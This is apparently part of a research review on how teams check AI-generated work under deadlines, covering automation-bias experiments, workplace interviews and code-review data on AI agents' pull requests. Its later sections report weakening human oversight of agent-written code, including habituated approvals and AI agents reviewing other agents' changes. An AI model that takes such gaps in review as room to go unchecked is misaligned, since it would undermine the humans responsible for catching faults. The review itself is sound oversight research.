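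The pairs were mostly strangers who met online for a day. They didn't have to build anything or deal with its faults, and most had little experience with chatbots. A team that has worked together for years might challenge the AI more, because its members know each other's weak spots, or less, because they are used to trusting each other's work. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and would probably improve the ideas further, but that wouldn't necessarily make people better at choosing among those ideas.

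### One AI for the team or one each

At Procter & Gamble, one member of each pair shared a screen and submitted the work, whereas in many offices everyone has their own AI account. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong, 2024) compared shared and individual access. The researchers put 435 working professionals and students into 122 teams of three to five. Some teams had no AI, some had a single ChatGPT access point and some had one for each member. Every team wrote a series of articles about job hunting for students and a digital strategy for a retail chain.

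Six raters scored each piece of work from 1 to 10. The average was 5.59 without AI, 5.99 with one AI per team and 5.97 with one per member. AI raised the average by about 0.4 points, but giving every member one did not raise it further. Teams with one AI per member were more likely to do very well or very badly. Larger teams and teams whose members knew each other seemed to benefit more from having several AIs, though most of this evidence is weak.

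In the teams with one AI each, results were better when one or a few members wrote most of the prompt text. Li and colleagues conclude that teams may benefit from "AI specialists", but they didn't assign anyone to this role. A team that happens to include a skilled ChatGPT user will probably let that person do most of the prompting, and may do better because of that person's skill.

Specialists could also make checking harder. If one engineer does all the prompting, the others see only the finished document, not what the AI was asked or which earlier answers were wrong. Giving everyone a separate account creates a similar problem, because nobody sees how the others got their answers. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) argues that personal AI tools may create private silos of this kind under deadline pressure. It proposes tools that connect people's work and expose their disagreements,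 but notes that such collective evaluation "remains to be tested".

Prompting together is one way to keep everyone informed. In *When Teams Embrace AI*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2024) watched nine pairs, mostly students, design a stage set inspired by a Dylan Thomas poem during a two-hour online workshop. The pairs used the image generator Midjourney and could also use ChatGPT. Four pairs worked out a plot before generating images, while the other five started from a visual concept.

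In interviews afterwards, participants said they had asked their partner's opinion of both the prompts and the images. This is checking in a loose sense, done during the work instead of at a later review. However, talking about how to word a prompt sometimes displaced talking about the design. Han and colleagues suggest that having a human partner reduced people's reliance on the AI, but the study can't establish this because no one worked alone. It also couldn't count mistakes, because a stage set has no correct answer.

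### Does a second person catch more?

If the clinic team's product manager and designer each had an independent 50% chance of noticing that the AI's interview summary left out the family accounts, both would overlook the omission only a quarter of the time. Experiments with flight crews in the 1990s tested whether a second person reduces missed problems this much when people use automated aids.

The psychologist Linda Skitka ran these experiments with Kathleen Mosier, who studied automation in aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simple flight simulator. Students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and recommended a response. The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the map and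 gauges were always right, so they could check it with just a glance.

The aid created opportunities for two kinds of error:

- **Omission errors:** the aid failed to announce an event, and the student missed it.
- **Commission errors:** the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the student followed it.

In the first experiment, 80 students flew alone, half of them with the aid. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid still improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89, because it was usually right. Students who felt that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

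The second experiment compared 48 students flying alone with 48 two-person crews. The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. The averages across all crews show how far this was from two people checking independently:

| | Average errors, out of 6 | What two independent checkers would average |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed | 1.85 | 0.57 |
| Wrong instructions followed | 3.25 | 1.76 |

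The last column shows the errors expected from two people if an error gets through only when both make it. Since crew size made no difference, the averages are used as one person's error rates. For missed events, the rate is 1.85/6, or 31%. Squaring it gives about 9.5%, or 0.57 out of 6. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the second person, but probably not one this large.

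There are at least two possible reasons. Each crew member may have relied on the other to watch the gauges. The co-pilots also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties, and only the pilot could press the buttons. The experiment can't show how much each reason contributed. Both would apply on the clinic team, where the designer has screens to finish and may assume that the product manager has read the transcripts.

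In Skitka's experiment, telling crews that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't significantly reduce errors, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. It didn't reduce missed events, and the published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), reports the same result. The missing family accounts are more like a missed event, since nothing in the summary prompts the reader to look for them. If the result carries over, warning the team about automation bias would do little to help them find this omission.

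A parallel study at NASA found that professional pilots in two-person crews made these errors too. It had no pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

These experiments are only loosely comparable to design work. The simulator required responses to events that passed in seconds, and the students had no stake in the flight. Two designers can read a summary at different times and compare notes. They can also each take specific things to check, which the crews did not do. Still, the result shows that adding a person without changing anything else may help very little.

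Newer studies with generative AI address parts of the same question. Students in *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) used tests to check AI output less often on team assignments than on individual ones, 13.8% compared with 33.2%. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams played a question-answering game with help from two AIs. They tended to treat agreement as a sign that an answer was right:

- When a team was wrong and both AIs gave the same right answer, the team switched to it 82% of the time, compared with 68% on average.
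- When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.
- When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time.

Teams that were good at answering questions weren't necessarily good at using the AIs. One strong team rejected too much correct advice, while a weak team accepted too much wrong advice. Everyone played in a team, so the study doesn't show whether a person would have judged the advice better or worse alone.

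Using one AI to check another may be risky. If the clinic team's AI code reviewer approves the AI-written code, that should reassure the lead only if the two AIs don't share the same mistake, and both may be working from the same faulty brief. Advice from several AIs can still help. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), individuals were more accurate on two of three tasks with advice from three AIs than from one. On one of those two tasks, predicting people's incomes, accuracy rose from about 71% to 74%. Five advisers weren't clearly better than one.

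None of these newer studies combines the most relevant parts of the flight-crew experiment. The Procter & Gamble experiment randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, but didn't plant mistakes in the AI's output. A closer counterpart would give individuals and pairs the same AI summary with a few known omissions, then record who opened the sources and which omissions they found.

### What the team experiments did with time

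None of the truss, drone, Procter & Gamble, ChatGPT-team, stage-design or flight-crew experiments compared teams under a tight deadline with teams under a loose one. The truss and drone experiments changed the problem halfway through, which may have made people feel rushed, but this did not test the effect of having less time. Han and colleagues gave every pair the same two-hour workshop. Skitka varied the crew, the training and the prompt to verify.

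The Procter & Gamble researchers and Li and colleagues measured completion time, which participants partly choose, unlike a deadline imposed by the researcher. Their results differ on whether AI saves teams time. Pairs with AI at Procter & Gamble spent 12.7% less time than people working alone without it, but in Li and colleagues' experiment, teams with AI took about as long as teams without it.

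Li and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of time in a second experiment, in which 139 people did the same tasks alone with ChatGPT. They finished much faster than the teams but scored lower, averaging 5.22 compared with 5.59 for teams without AI. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, the scores of these two groups did not differ significantly, but teams with AI still did better.

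Perhaps people working alone with ChatGPT stop too soon and would match a human team if they kept going. That would fit Zhi and colleagues' finding that people who started with AI seemed to stop looking for arguments too early. But people who care more about a task tend to spend longer on it and do it better, so making those who finish quickly spend longer might not improve their work. Li and colleagues also recruited the people who worked alone with ChatGPT separately, instead of assigning participants at random to work alone or in a team.

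These two experiments can't show whether higher stakes make a team check more, because performance pressure didn't vary between their groups either. Every group at Procter & Gamble competed to have its best proposals shown to business leaders, and Li and colleagues offered all their teams a gift worth about $50 for finishing in the top 20%.

The experiments on individuals remain the better evidence on deadlines, but a team, unlike one person, can respond to a deadline by splitting up the work. On Thursday afternoon the clinic team's two engineers might stop reading each other's pull requests so that both can keep coding. Each would then be in much the same position as Skitka's co-pilots, nominally responsible for watching but busy with something else. A team might instead put its best reviewer on the riskiest item. To find out which response is more common, researchers would have to give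 comparable teams different amounts of time and record who checks what.

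## Interviews and observation in design workplaces and short projects

None of the team experiments gave some teams less time than others, so they can't show how a design team's checking changes as a deadline approaches. In other studies, researchers have interviewed designers, product managers and engineers about how AI output moves through their teams, and have observed people during short projects. These studies can suggest why someone skipped a check, which an experiment that records only final answers can't. Most of them involved between four and 22 people, so they can't reliably show how often people skip checks.

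### What managers count as value

For *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026) held online workshops with 15 UX professionals in the United States, Canada and South Korea, then interviewed 14 of them individually. In the workshops, each person planned how a fictional organisation would adopt AI, drawing on their own workplace if they wished. This let people discuss awkward situations without naming an employer, but some of the material mixes experience with imagination.

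The designers mostly used AI to save time, as their managers wanted. Leaders tended to look at productivity and cost savings, and companies often measured how many people had signed up for a tool or downloaded it. These counts don't include the time a designer spends checking whether an AI-generated screen works. Two senior designers said that their tools needed constant checking and adjustment, which added to their workload. Cha and colleagues call this work hidden labour because formal assessments of AI tools often overlooked it.

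Some of the pressure to use AI had little to do with whether it helped. One designer said the business wanted AI-generated interfaces even though the current results were "trash". A consultant described having to push team members who refused to use AI on ethical grounds. Neither account shows that anyone checked AI output less. But if the clinic team's managers praised the designer for using AI and ignored the time spent testing the screens with a patient, the designer would have a reason to skip the test.

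Some participants said that colleagues used AI output without verifying it and even boasted that AI had done all the work. One recalled coworkers submitting strategy documents with links that were invented or didn't work. A research manager remembered someone at a previous employer who fed large datasets into an AI tool without setting any limits and got plausible but inaccurate results. These accounts are second-hand, and the colleagues might have described more checking than their critics saw. The bad links are still fairly good evidence that output went unchecked, since clicking on a link takes only a few seconds.

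### When the AI does the reviewing

In most design teams the AI produces work and people judge it. Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, studied a Japanese online advertising company where people produce the work and an AI scores it. They interviewed 12 designers and three managers in 2024 and visited the company once. The tool, which they call AdScoreAI, predicts how well an advertisement will perform, using measures such as how often people click on it. Each job goes through four steps:

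1. A salesperson passes on the client's request.
2. The designer uploads several versions and compares their scores with the score of the campaign's best-performing advertisement.
3. The designer keeps making changes until a version beats that benchmark and also meets the designer's own standard.
4. The design goes to the sales department, normally without another designer looking at it.

Designers submit about nine designs a day and spend about 50 minutes on each, which adds up to seven and a half hours. Reviewing a colleague's nine designs for ten minutes each would take each designer another hour and a half.

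Several designers deferred to the score. One accepted anything above the benchmark because "there's no time", and also believed that a winning score guaranteed some effectiveness. Another found it easier to let the AI choose when there were many projects and little time. A third considered the AI more objective than people, giving the example of a woman in her twenties who has to design for men in their sixties.

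One of the most experienced designers, who had joined the company before it introduced AdScoreAI in 2020, resisted the tool most strongly. This designer lost all trust in it when a picture of the Earth exploding scored highly in a project aimed at women. They also struggled to accept high scores for advertisements with hard-to-read text. But company rules still required them to beat the benchmark, so they had to keep relying on the tool.

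One designer felt more frustrated than grateful towards the AI when time was short, and ten of the 12 complained about making small adjustments just to raise a score. One admitted to using "non-essential strategies" to win when time was tight. When designers have to beat a score by the end of the hour, they aim for the score itself, so a win is weaker evidence that the advertisement is good.

AdScoreAI also reversed the order of work. Designers used to start with the finished advertisement in mind and work backwards from it. With the tool, they compared scores at every step and kept the better version, and one designer said they now started without imagining the goal. Without a goal to check versions against, a designer has less basis for rejecting one that scores well. Some said they had adapted, and one could again make the designs they wanted.

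The company has an advantage over the clinic team because it soon finds out how each advertisement performs. One designer used to aim for the highest possible scores, but noticed that they didn't always bring better results and now aims only to beat the benchmark. Experience made this designer rely less on the score, but the rule prevented any further reduction.

Resistance may be more common than these interviews suggest. Most of the researchers worked for the parent company, which developed AdScoreAI, and an operations manager selected the designers. Ogawa and colleagues acknowledge that people who couldn't tolerate the tool may have left. The AI didn't create the time pressure, since the company already favoured producing many designs before it had the tool.

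### Who reviews an AI-built prototype

Product teams have started to build working prototypes by describing what they want in ordinary language and letting an AI write the code, a practice known as vibe coding. Li, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, interviewed 22 designers, engineers, product managers, researchers and founders who had done this. They describe four stages:

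| Stage | What people do | What they do to catch faults |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and ideas | Break the problem into parts and collect references such as earlier designs | State their assumptions and the result they want |
| Generation | Let the AI build the prototype, then refine it | Change a little at a time and go back if something fails |
| Debugging and editing | Correct the code by hand | Make sure they understand the code, especially in unusual cases |
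| Testing and review | Use the prototype as a user would | Check that it behaves correctly, not just that it looks right |

People often go back to an earlier stage when they find a problem. The last column describes good practice as the participants reported it. Li, Hou and colleagues did not watch anyone work, so some participants may have skipped steps they recommended.

A designer who can't code can do much of the first two stages alone, but debugging usually needs someone who understands the code. The participants described engineers moving from building prototypes to reviewing and integrating AI-generated ones, and senior staff moving towards oversight. Product managers had difficulty judging whether the code was correct and relied on others to check it. One of Cha and colleagues' participants, a product designer who couldn't code, had just submitted a pull request and said it needed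 only an engineer's review. On the clinic team, that review would have to fit into the lead's four hours.

Many of the 22 people used these tools mainly for early ideas or personal projects, where a missed fault in a prototype often does little harm. The risk comes when a team releases the prototype as a product. One product manager said that an interface looked fine but wasn't fit for a large audience, because it hadn't been through any real security checks or code review. A colleague couldn't tell that from the screen alone.

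### Two days to build, 100 minutes to write

At a hackathon, teams build something, usually software, within a day or two. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026) studied a 28-hour hackathon in central Europe with 90 participants in ten teams. They interviewed one person from each of four teams. None of the four teams had rules about AI, but all four interviewees said they wanted to check or adjust its output before using it. One insisted on going through the code line by line and said their team had also compared one AI model's answers with another's.

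One hackathon participant, a computer science student, normally gives the AI small tasks so that they can understand each piece of code before adding it to their own. Because of the deadline, they let it write bigger pieces, and afterwards they were afraid of not being able to explain every detail. Zhou and colleagues refer to "participants" who gave up small, reviewable pieces, but they report only this student's account of doing so.

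A single case suggests that deadlines can weaken checking in a way the mathematical models leave out. A team can keep its review step but make the review harder by giving the reviewer too much at once. If the clinic team's engineers combined their two pull requests into one on Thursday, the lead would have one fewer item on the list, but the combined request would be harder to understand.

All four hackathon participants said they checked AI output, whereas interviewees in Cha and colleagues' study described coworkers who hadn't. The groups may have differed, but people also tend to notice others' lapses more than their own. The hackathon participants had another reason to describe their use of AI as careful, because the judges gave credit for using it skilfully.

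*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* includes some observation as well as people's own accounts. Twelve researchers from one organisation, in three teams of four, had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with AI tools. A silent observer in each team logged the team's AI interactions and what happened to the output:

| Recorded decision | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 1 |
| Modified | 5 |
| Rejected | 0 |
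| None recorded | 27 |

Observers recorded no decision for 27 of the 33 outputs (82%), but some of these may have been checked. Observers could record a decision only if the team made it visibly. If a researcher read an answer on their own screen, saw that it was wrong and closed the window, the log entry would be blank. It would also be blank if a researcher put off the decision or the observer was too busy to write it down.

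The completed entries don't show how many outputs were checked either, since someone can accept an output without checking it. If modifying an output counts as checking it, the share checked could be anywhere from 15% (five of 33) to 100%. The log also contains fewer than three interactions per researcher, so it probably missed a lot of private AI use.

The researchers' comments are better evidence that checking suffered. Two of the three teams said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". The third said during the session that it had no time to take in the AI's results and make informed decisions about them.

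Two teams changed how they used AI. One decided after about half an hour not to use it to design their experiment, the stage where a mistake would have been hardest to recover from. That seems a sensible use of limited review capacity. The other had been using prompts that set up an adversarial exchange with the AI, but switched to direct ones because the exchange wasn't working in the time available. This made the work easier but may also have removed a source of criticism. The sprint had no comparison group without AI or with more time, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from the AI and how much from the time limit.

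### The same students, alone and in teams

The student study has more participants and a clearer comparison. *Less Deliberate in Teams* followed 96 students on a university data course in the United States over about ten weeks. They did three assignments alone and three in teams, in mixed order. After each assignment, they answered a survey on whether they had used an AI model and how they had checked its output.

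The headline fall in testing, from 33.2% to 13.8%, includes answers from students who hadn't used AI and so had nothing to check. The figures for AI users alone are more informative:

| Among students who used AI | Individual assignments | Team assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Ran tests on the output | 59.5% | 20.5% |
| Did not check the output | 3.7% | 8.1% |

The first team assignment makes this comparison less fair because it had no code to test. Teams only had to choose a topic, write research questions and find data. Of the 38 students who used AI for it, five ran tests and eight did no checking. The published figures imply that on the other two team assignments, which involved coding, about 22% of AI users ran tests and about 5% did no checking. So this planning assignment explains most of the rise in students who checked nothing, but not the fall in testing.

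Two other things could explain part of that fall. A team may have one person test everything. In a team of four, only 25% of members would then report running tests, even though the team had tested all its code. The survey may also have recorded answers differently for the two kinds of assignment. The published totals imply that students named about 1.6 ways of checking on each individual assignment but only about one on each team assignment. They may have checked in fewer ways on team assignments, but if the team surveys recorded only one answer per person, the fall in testing would look larger than it was.

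The paper suggests that students in teams expected someone else to catch errors, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. That would fit Skitka's study of flight crews, in which a second person made no significant difference. But the surveys had no question about what students expected of their teammates, so the explanation could instead be a sensible division of work.

### Nobody owns the check

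Participants in several of these studies agreed that a person, not the AI, is responsible for AI-assisted work, but it was less clear which person. In the prototype interviews, many people felt that work was theirs if they had set its goals, even if the AI had done most of the building. But a product manager said that anyone could now change AI drafts, so a design no longer felt like their own. A designer said that vibe coding could blur responsibilities in large organisations. A university researcher wanted teams to keep track of "who signed off on what". These are three of the 22 people interviewed, and none of them described a specific fault that was missed because nobody was responsible for checking.

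Other accounts suggest that clear ownership isn't enough. At the advertising company, one designer is in charge of each design, so there is little doubt about who should judge it, but one designer accepted any winning score for lack of time. The hackathon student who let the AI write bigger pieces also believed that people must be able to explain and take responsibility for whatever they contribute. On the clinic team, making the product manager responsible for the interview summary would settle who should read the transcripts but wouldn't give the manager an hour to read them.

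### AI sessions that colleagues can't see

In software teams, a product owner decides what the developers should build and in what order. For *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer*, Steghöfer (2026) interviewed eight product owners at XITASO, a German software company with 240 employees. Seven used AI to refine the descriptions of planned work. One had connected Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to the team's task list and source code, and could then ask the AI whether a requirement was feasible instead of waiting for a meeting with the developers.

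This saves time, but such meetings also let developers hear why a requirement exists and raise objections. Steghöfer finds that a private conversation with an AI can replace this shared discussion, and that developers don't always welcome the results. If the clinic team had discussed Monday's brief together, an engineer with children might have asked how a parent books for a child. An AI working from the faulty summary could easily confirm that one patient per account was feasible.

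The same problem appeared on a small scale in the research sprint, where Claude wrote a hypothesis summary for one team using unexplained acronyms, and other members found it difficult to understand. People need to understand a summary to check it. When asked what they would change, all three teams wanted to work through the stages together instead of in parallel, and none wanted a stronger model.

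In the workplace studies, the evidence that AI results replace discussion with colleagues comes from individual accounts. One advertising designer used to ask colleagues what they thought of a design but no longer needed to, because the score gave an answer. A senior UX designer in the workshops said that people treated AI results as an easy answer because they were "less political" than a colleague's opinion, and so stopped debating. A colleague's objection is one of the few checks available for a concept screen, though neither designer described the change as a loss of checking.

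Others were glad to have less discussion. A product manager in the prototype interviews complained that conventional design files filled up with comments from everyone, and a designer-developer liked doing both jobs because it avoided arguments. Some also found that a working prototype made it easier to talk to engineers. These accounts are compatible if AI reduces discussion while someone is making a prototype and improves it once there is something to show. The earlier discussion would have mattered more for the clinic team, because a polished prototype with one patient per account wouldn't prompt anyone to think of families.

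The XITASO findings probably describe a favourable case. Steghöfer, the company's head of research and innovation, chose product owners who already used AI and had at least five years' experience. They would be better able than beginners to notice a bad requirement without the developers' help.

### Disclosure at handoff

Colleagues who can't see an AI session can still be told about it. A design intern in the UX workshops thought it important for people passing work on to say whether they had used AI. Several participants compared this to Wikipedia's rule that writers cite their sources. In the prototype interviews, participants agreed that teams needed to know which parts of the work came from AI. The university researcher who wanted a record of sign-offs proposed treating the AI like a co-author and keeping the prompts and later edits.

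These people described what they thought should happen, and their accounts don't show how often it does. Earlier research cited in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* suggests it often doesn't. Workers in that research assumed clients could tell when they had used AI, so they disclosed it only passively, even when clients wanted to be told.

Disclosing AI use helps a reviewer decide where to look, but the reviewer still doesn't know what the sender has already checked. The label "AI wrote this summary" leaves open whether anyone has read the transcripts. If the sender added "and I compared it with four of the twelve transcripts", the clinic team's designer would know that eight remain. The requested record of who signed off on what would come closer to providing this information than an AI label does.

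People also have reasons not to disclose that they used AI. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* also cites studies in which disclosing AI use reduced other people's trust in the user or made the user seem less competent. An engineer with under three years' experience told Li, Hou and colleagues about feeling ashamed to use AI in front of sceptical senior engineers. If that feeling is common, the junior staff who would benefit most from a review may be the least willing to say they used AI.

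Slow approval can also discourage designers from disclosing their use of AI. Cha and colleagues heard that people in large firms often used AI unofficially before the company had approved it. One researcher said approval sometimes came in week seven of an eight-week project. A designer who had used an unapproved tool in week three could hardly mention it at the handoff without admitting to breaking the rules.

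### Knowing enough to notice a fault

One hackathon participant, a software engineer working on a data science problem, could tell in familiar work when the AI was making things up. At the hackathon, they often couldn't tell whether it was doing the right thing because they weren't strong enough in mathematics. This is only one person's account, but it compares the same person's ability to check AI output in two fields.

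Three people in the other studies described how having the right knowledge helped. The research manager in the UX workshops caught the inaccurate analysis because of their quantitative expertise. In the prototype interviews, an engineer said that coding knowledge helped the team spot AI mistakes, and the university researcher said that every team needs someone who really knows the code. This fits the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which extra time helped mainly with errors that people knew enough to recognise. A later deadline might have helped the hackathon student who accepted bigger pieces of code, but probably not the engineer who didn't know the mathematics, unless it left enough time to learn it or find someone who did.

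AI can also help people learn. All four hackathon participants used it to get into unfamiliar subjects, but in different ways. One read other sources before asking the AI specific questions, and so had something to compare its answers with. Someone who learns a subject only from the AI may share its mistakes when checking its work.

Experience can also lead people to reject good output. The advertising designer who resisted AdScoreAI knew more than most colleagues but may still have been wrong about the exploding Earth. Ogawa and colleagues don't report how that advertisement performed, so the designer's resistance could have been good judgement or underreliance.

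### Speed as a sign of competence

People may also check less because fast work earns respect. The colleagues who boasted about fully AI-generated results presumably expected to impress others. In the same workshops, one researcher warned that people who don't use AI will be replaced by those who do, and Cha and colleagues report that teams celebrated keen early users as role models.

People who work faster may also get more work. A designer-developer at a small start-up told Li, Hou and colleagues that working faster with AI had meant getting more projects. If a team uses all the time AI saves for more projects, none of it is left for checking.

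The hackathon student understood what they were doing but couldn't reproduce it as quickly without AI, which made them doubt themselves when applying for jobs. A person who measures their ability by the AI's speed may see stopping to check as a sign of weakness, though the student didn't say so.

This mechanism has the weakest support, because nobody in these studies said they had skipped a check to look fast. There is also evidence against it. The engineer who felt ashamed of using AI said that senior developers valued clean, readable code and thought AI-generated code was wordy and looked "junior". In a team like that, handing in AI code quickly could damage someone's reputation, so a junior engineer who wanted to impress the seniors would have good reason to read it carefully first.

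## Review records from software product teams

Code review is the best-recorded form of checking in any of the design trades. The websites that host software teams' code keep every pull request, with the time it opened, each reviewer's verdict and each comment, so researchers don't have to rely only on what people remember and are willing to say in interviews. Feedback on a concept screen is more likely to come up in a meeting or a private design file, where researchers can't count it.

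### What happens in a code review

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, describe the usual sequence:

1. An author opens a pull request, which shows the lines of code they want to add, change or remove.
2. The author or a tool chooses one or more reviewers.
3. The reviewers read the changes and attach comments to particular lines.
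4. The author replies and revises the code.
5. The reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round.

Researchers have to infer how carefully people read code from how often they approve it, how much they comment and how long they take. Suppose the clinic team's lead opens a pull request, writes "What about parents?" beside the line that allows one patient per account, and asks for changes. The record contains the time, the comment and the verdict. But if the lead reads all 400 lines, finds nothing wrong and approves, the record looks the same as if they had approved without reading.

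### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for changes in these signs as people reviewed more AI-written code. They used a public dataset of pull requests that AI coding agents, such as GitHub Copilot and Devin, had submitted to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. They selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, ordered their 11,429 reviews by each person's experience, and divided them into tenths.

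| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's record to 13.5 hours in the second half.

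The rise of 14.5 percentage points is the difference between the two extremes. Between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, approval rose by only 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This smaller rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. Approval rose for 52% of the reviewers, fell for 28% and didn't change for the rest.

The approval rates look low because they count reviews, not pull requests, and most of these reviews contained only comments. A reviewer who comments on a pull request three times before approving it has an approval rate of 25%, while one who comments once before approving has a rate of 50%, even though both approved the change. Part of the rise could therefore mean that reviewers needed fewer rounds to reach the same decision.

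### Trust, backlog or habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- **Justified trust.** Reviewers learned that the agents' code was usually good and were right to approve more of it.
- **Backlog.** Reviewers had more waiting for them, so each change waited longer and they eventually let it through.
- **Habituation.** After many approvals without trouble, reviewers began to approve by reflex.

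Yu and colleagues favour habituation, made worse by a growing workload, as the explanation. Their main argument is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had simply come to trust the agents would have approved more but kept inspecting the code as closely.

The number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers read, though. If the clinic team's lead found faults in four of every ten AI pull requests in January and one in ten in July, they would comment less in July even if they read just as carefully. Approvals also probably carry fewer comments than other reviews. If they carried none, the other reviews in the earliest tenth must have averaged 1.40 comments each to produce the overall average of 1.01. With approval at 42.4%, the overall average would then fall to 0.576 × 1.40 = 0.81, close to the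 0.79 that Yu and colleagues found. Some approvals do have comments, so this exaggerates the effect, but much of the fall in comments could just reflect the rise in approvals.

The longer delay is most consistent with a backlog. It includes all the time a pull request waits before anyone opens it, so it is a poor measure of how long people spent reading. In Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, a sensible reviewer skips the check when the risk is below a threshold, and a longer queue raises that threshold. But longer delays were not clearly associated with higher approval in the records, and reviewers may have left the agents' work until last.

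A comparison with human-written code suggests that reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues collected reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects, and 728 people had reviewed both kinds. In January 2025, 30.7% of reviews of agents' pull requests were approvals, compared with 37.8% for people's. By June, the approval rate for people's pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' was about ten points higher.

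The extra approvals may have been deserved. All four main agents received updates during 2025, so their code may have improved. Developers may also have given agents more of the routine jobs and kept the difficult ones, which would raise approval of the agents' work and lower it for people's. The agents' changes stayed about the same size, but size is a weak guide to difficulty. Ten lines that handle passwords can be harder to judge than 200 lines of translated button labels.

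Yu and colleagues try to separate improvements in the code from changes in the reviewers by estimating the effects of experience and calendar date for each person. Experience seemed to matter and the date hardly did. But each person's experience increases with the date, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. The results also vary by agent. Approval of Copilot's work rose by 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). Approval of Devin's work rose by 3.8 points, which could be due to chance, and approval of the other two agents' work didn't clearly change.

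The study has no measure of code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. If they had known how many faults appeared after each approval, they could have tested the three explanations, which lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Faults in approved code | Reviewing in a quiet week |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | Stay level or fall | Still lenient, and rightly |
| Backlog | Rise when the queue is long | More careful again |
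| Habituation | Rise as the reviewer gains experience | Still lenient |

The last column would also help distinguish Hollnagel's trade-off from Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, but Yu and colleagues don't compare busy and quiet weeks. They recommend rotating reviewers, which might help with habit but wouldn't shorten a queue.

Agents were far weaker in early 2025 than in late 2026, so a reviewer who approves more of their output today has a better chance of being right. A rise in approval like the one in these results would therefore be weaker evidence of habituation now than it was then.

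### Whether anyone reviews the change at all

Yu and colleagues studied only reviewed changes, but Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) also included unreviewed ones in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They collected pull requests from 2,860 public projects that had merged, or at least received, work from both agents and people. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' merged changes had no recorded human review. By February 2026, this share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the roughly 14% for human-written changes.

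Agarwal and colleagues point out that this trend is the opposite of the one in *Habituation at the Gate*. The two are compatible if reviewers now look at more of the agents' changes but less closely at each. The periods also barely overlap, since one set of records ends in July 2025 and the other has few agent changes before May. If the same people have to review changes that used to go through without review, the wider coverage could create a backlog.

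Merge times partly support that idea. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, while the median for human-written changes rose from about five hours to eight. The agents' changes would take longer because somebody now reviewed them, but that can't explain the increase for human-written changes.

Projects also seem to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. Among projects that merged some work without review, nobody reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. This triage may be less sensible than it looks. A faulty test can't break the product directly, but it can let mistakes in other code through, as the clinic team's tests did.

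It is also debatable who counts as a reviewer when an AI wrote the code. Agarwal and colleagues sorted pull requests by which people took part in the review, then averaged the shares across projects over the whole period:

| People in the review | Agents' changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
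| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who ran the agent counts as the author, someone else reviewed 25% of the agents' changes and 48% of the human-written ones. If that person counts as an independent reviewer, the agents' share rises to about 66%, which is higher than the share for human-written changes. The first count seems more useful for the clinic team. An engineer who asks an AI to build the agreed screens and then reads its code could catch a programming mistake, but is working from the same faulty brief as the AI.

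Many reviews involve no people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but other AI agents alone did 58% of those reviews, and people alone did 8%. A person therefore took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests. On the agents' pull requests, 26% of people's comments were instructions to steer an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written work. A company that counted every recorded review could report good coverage even if few colleagues read the code.

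### What reviewers report

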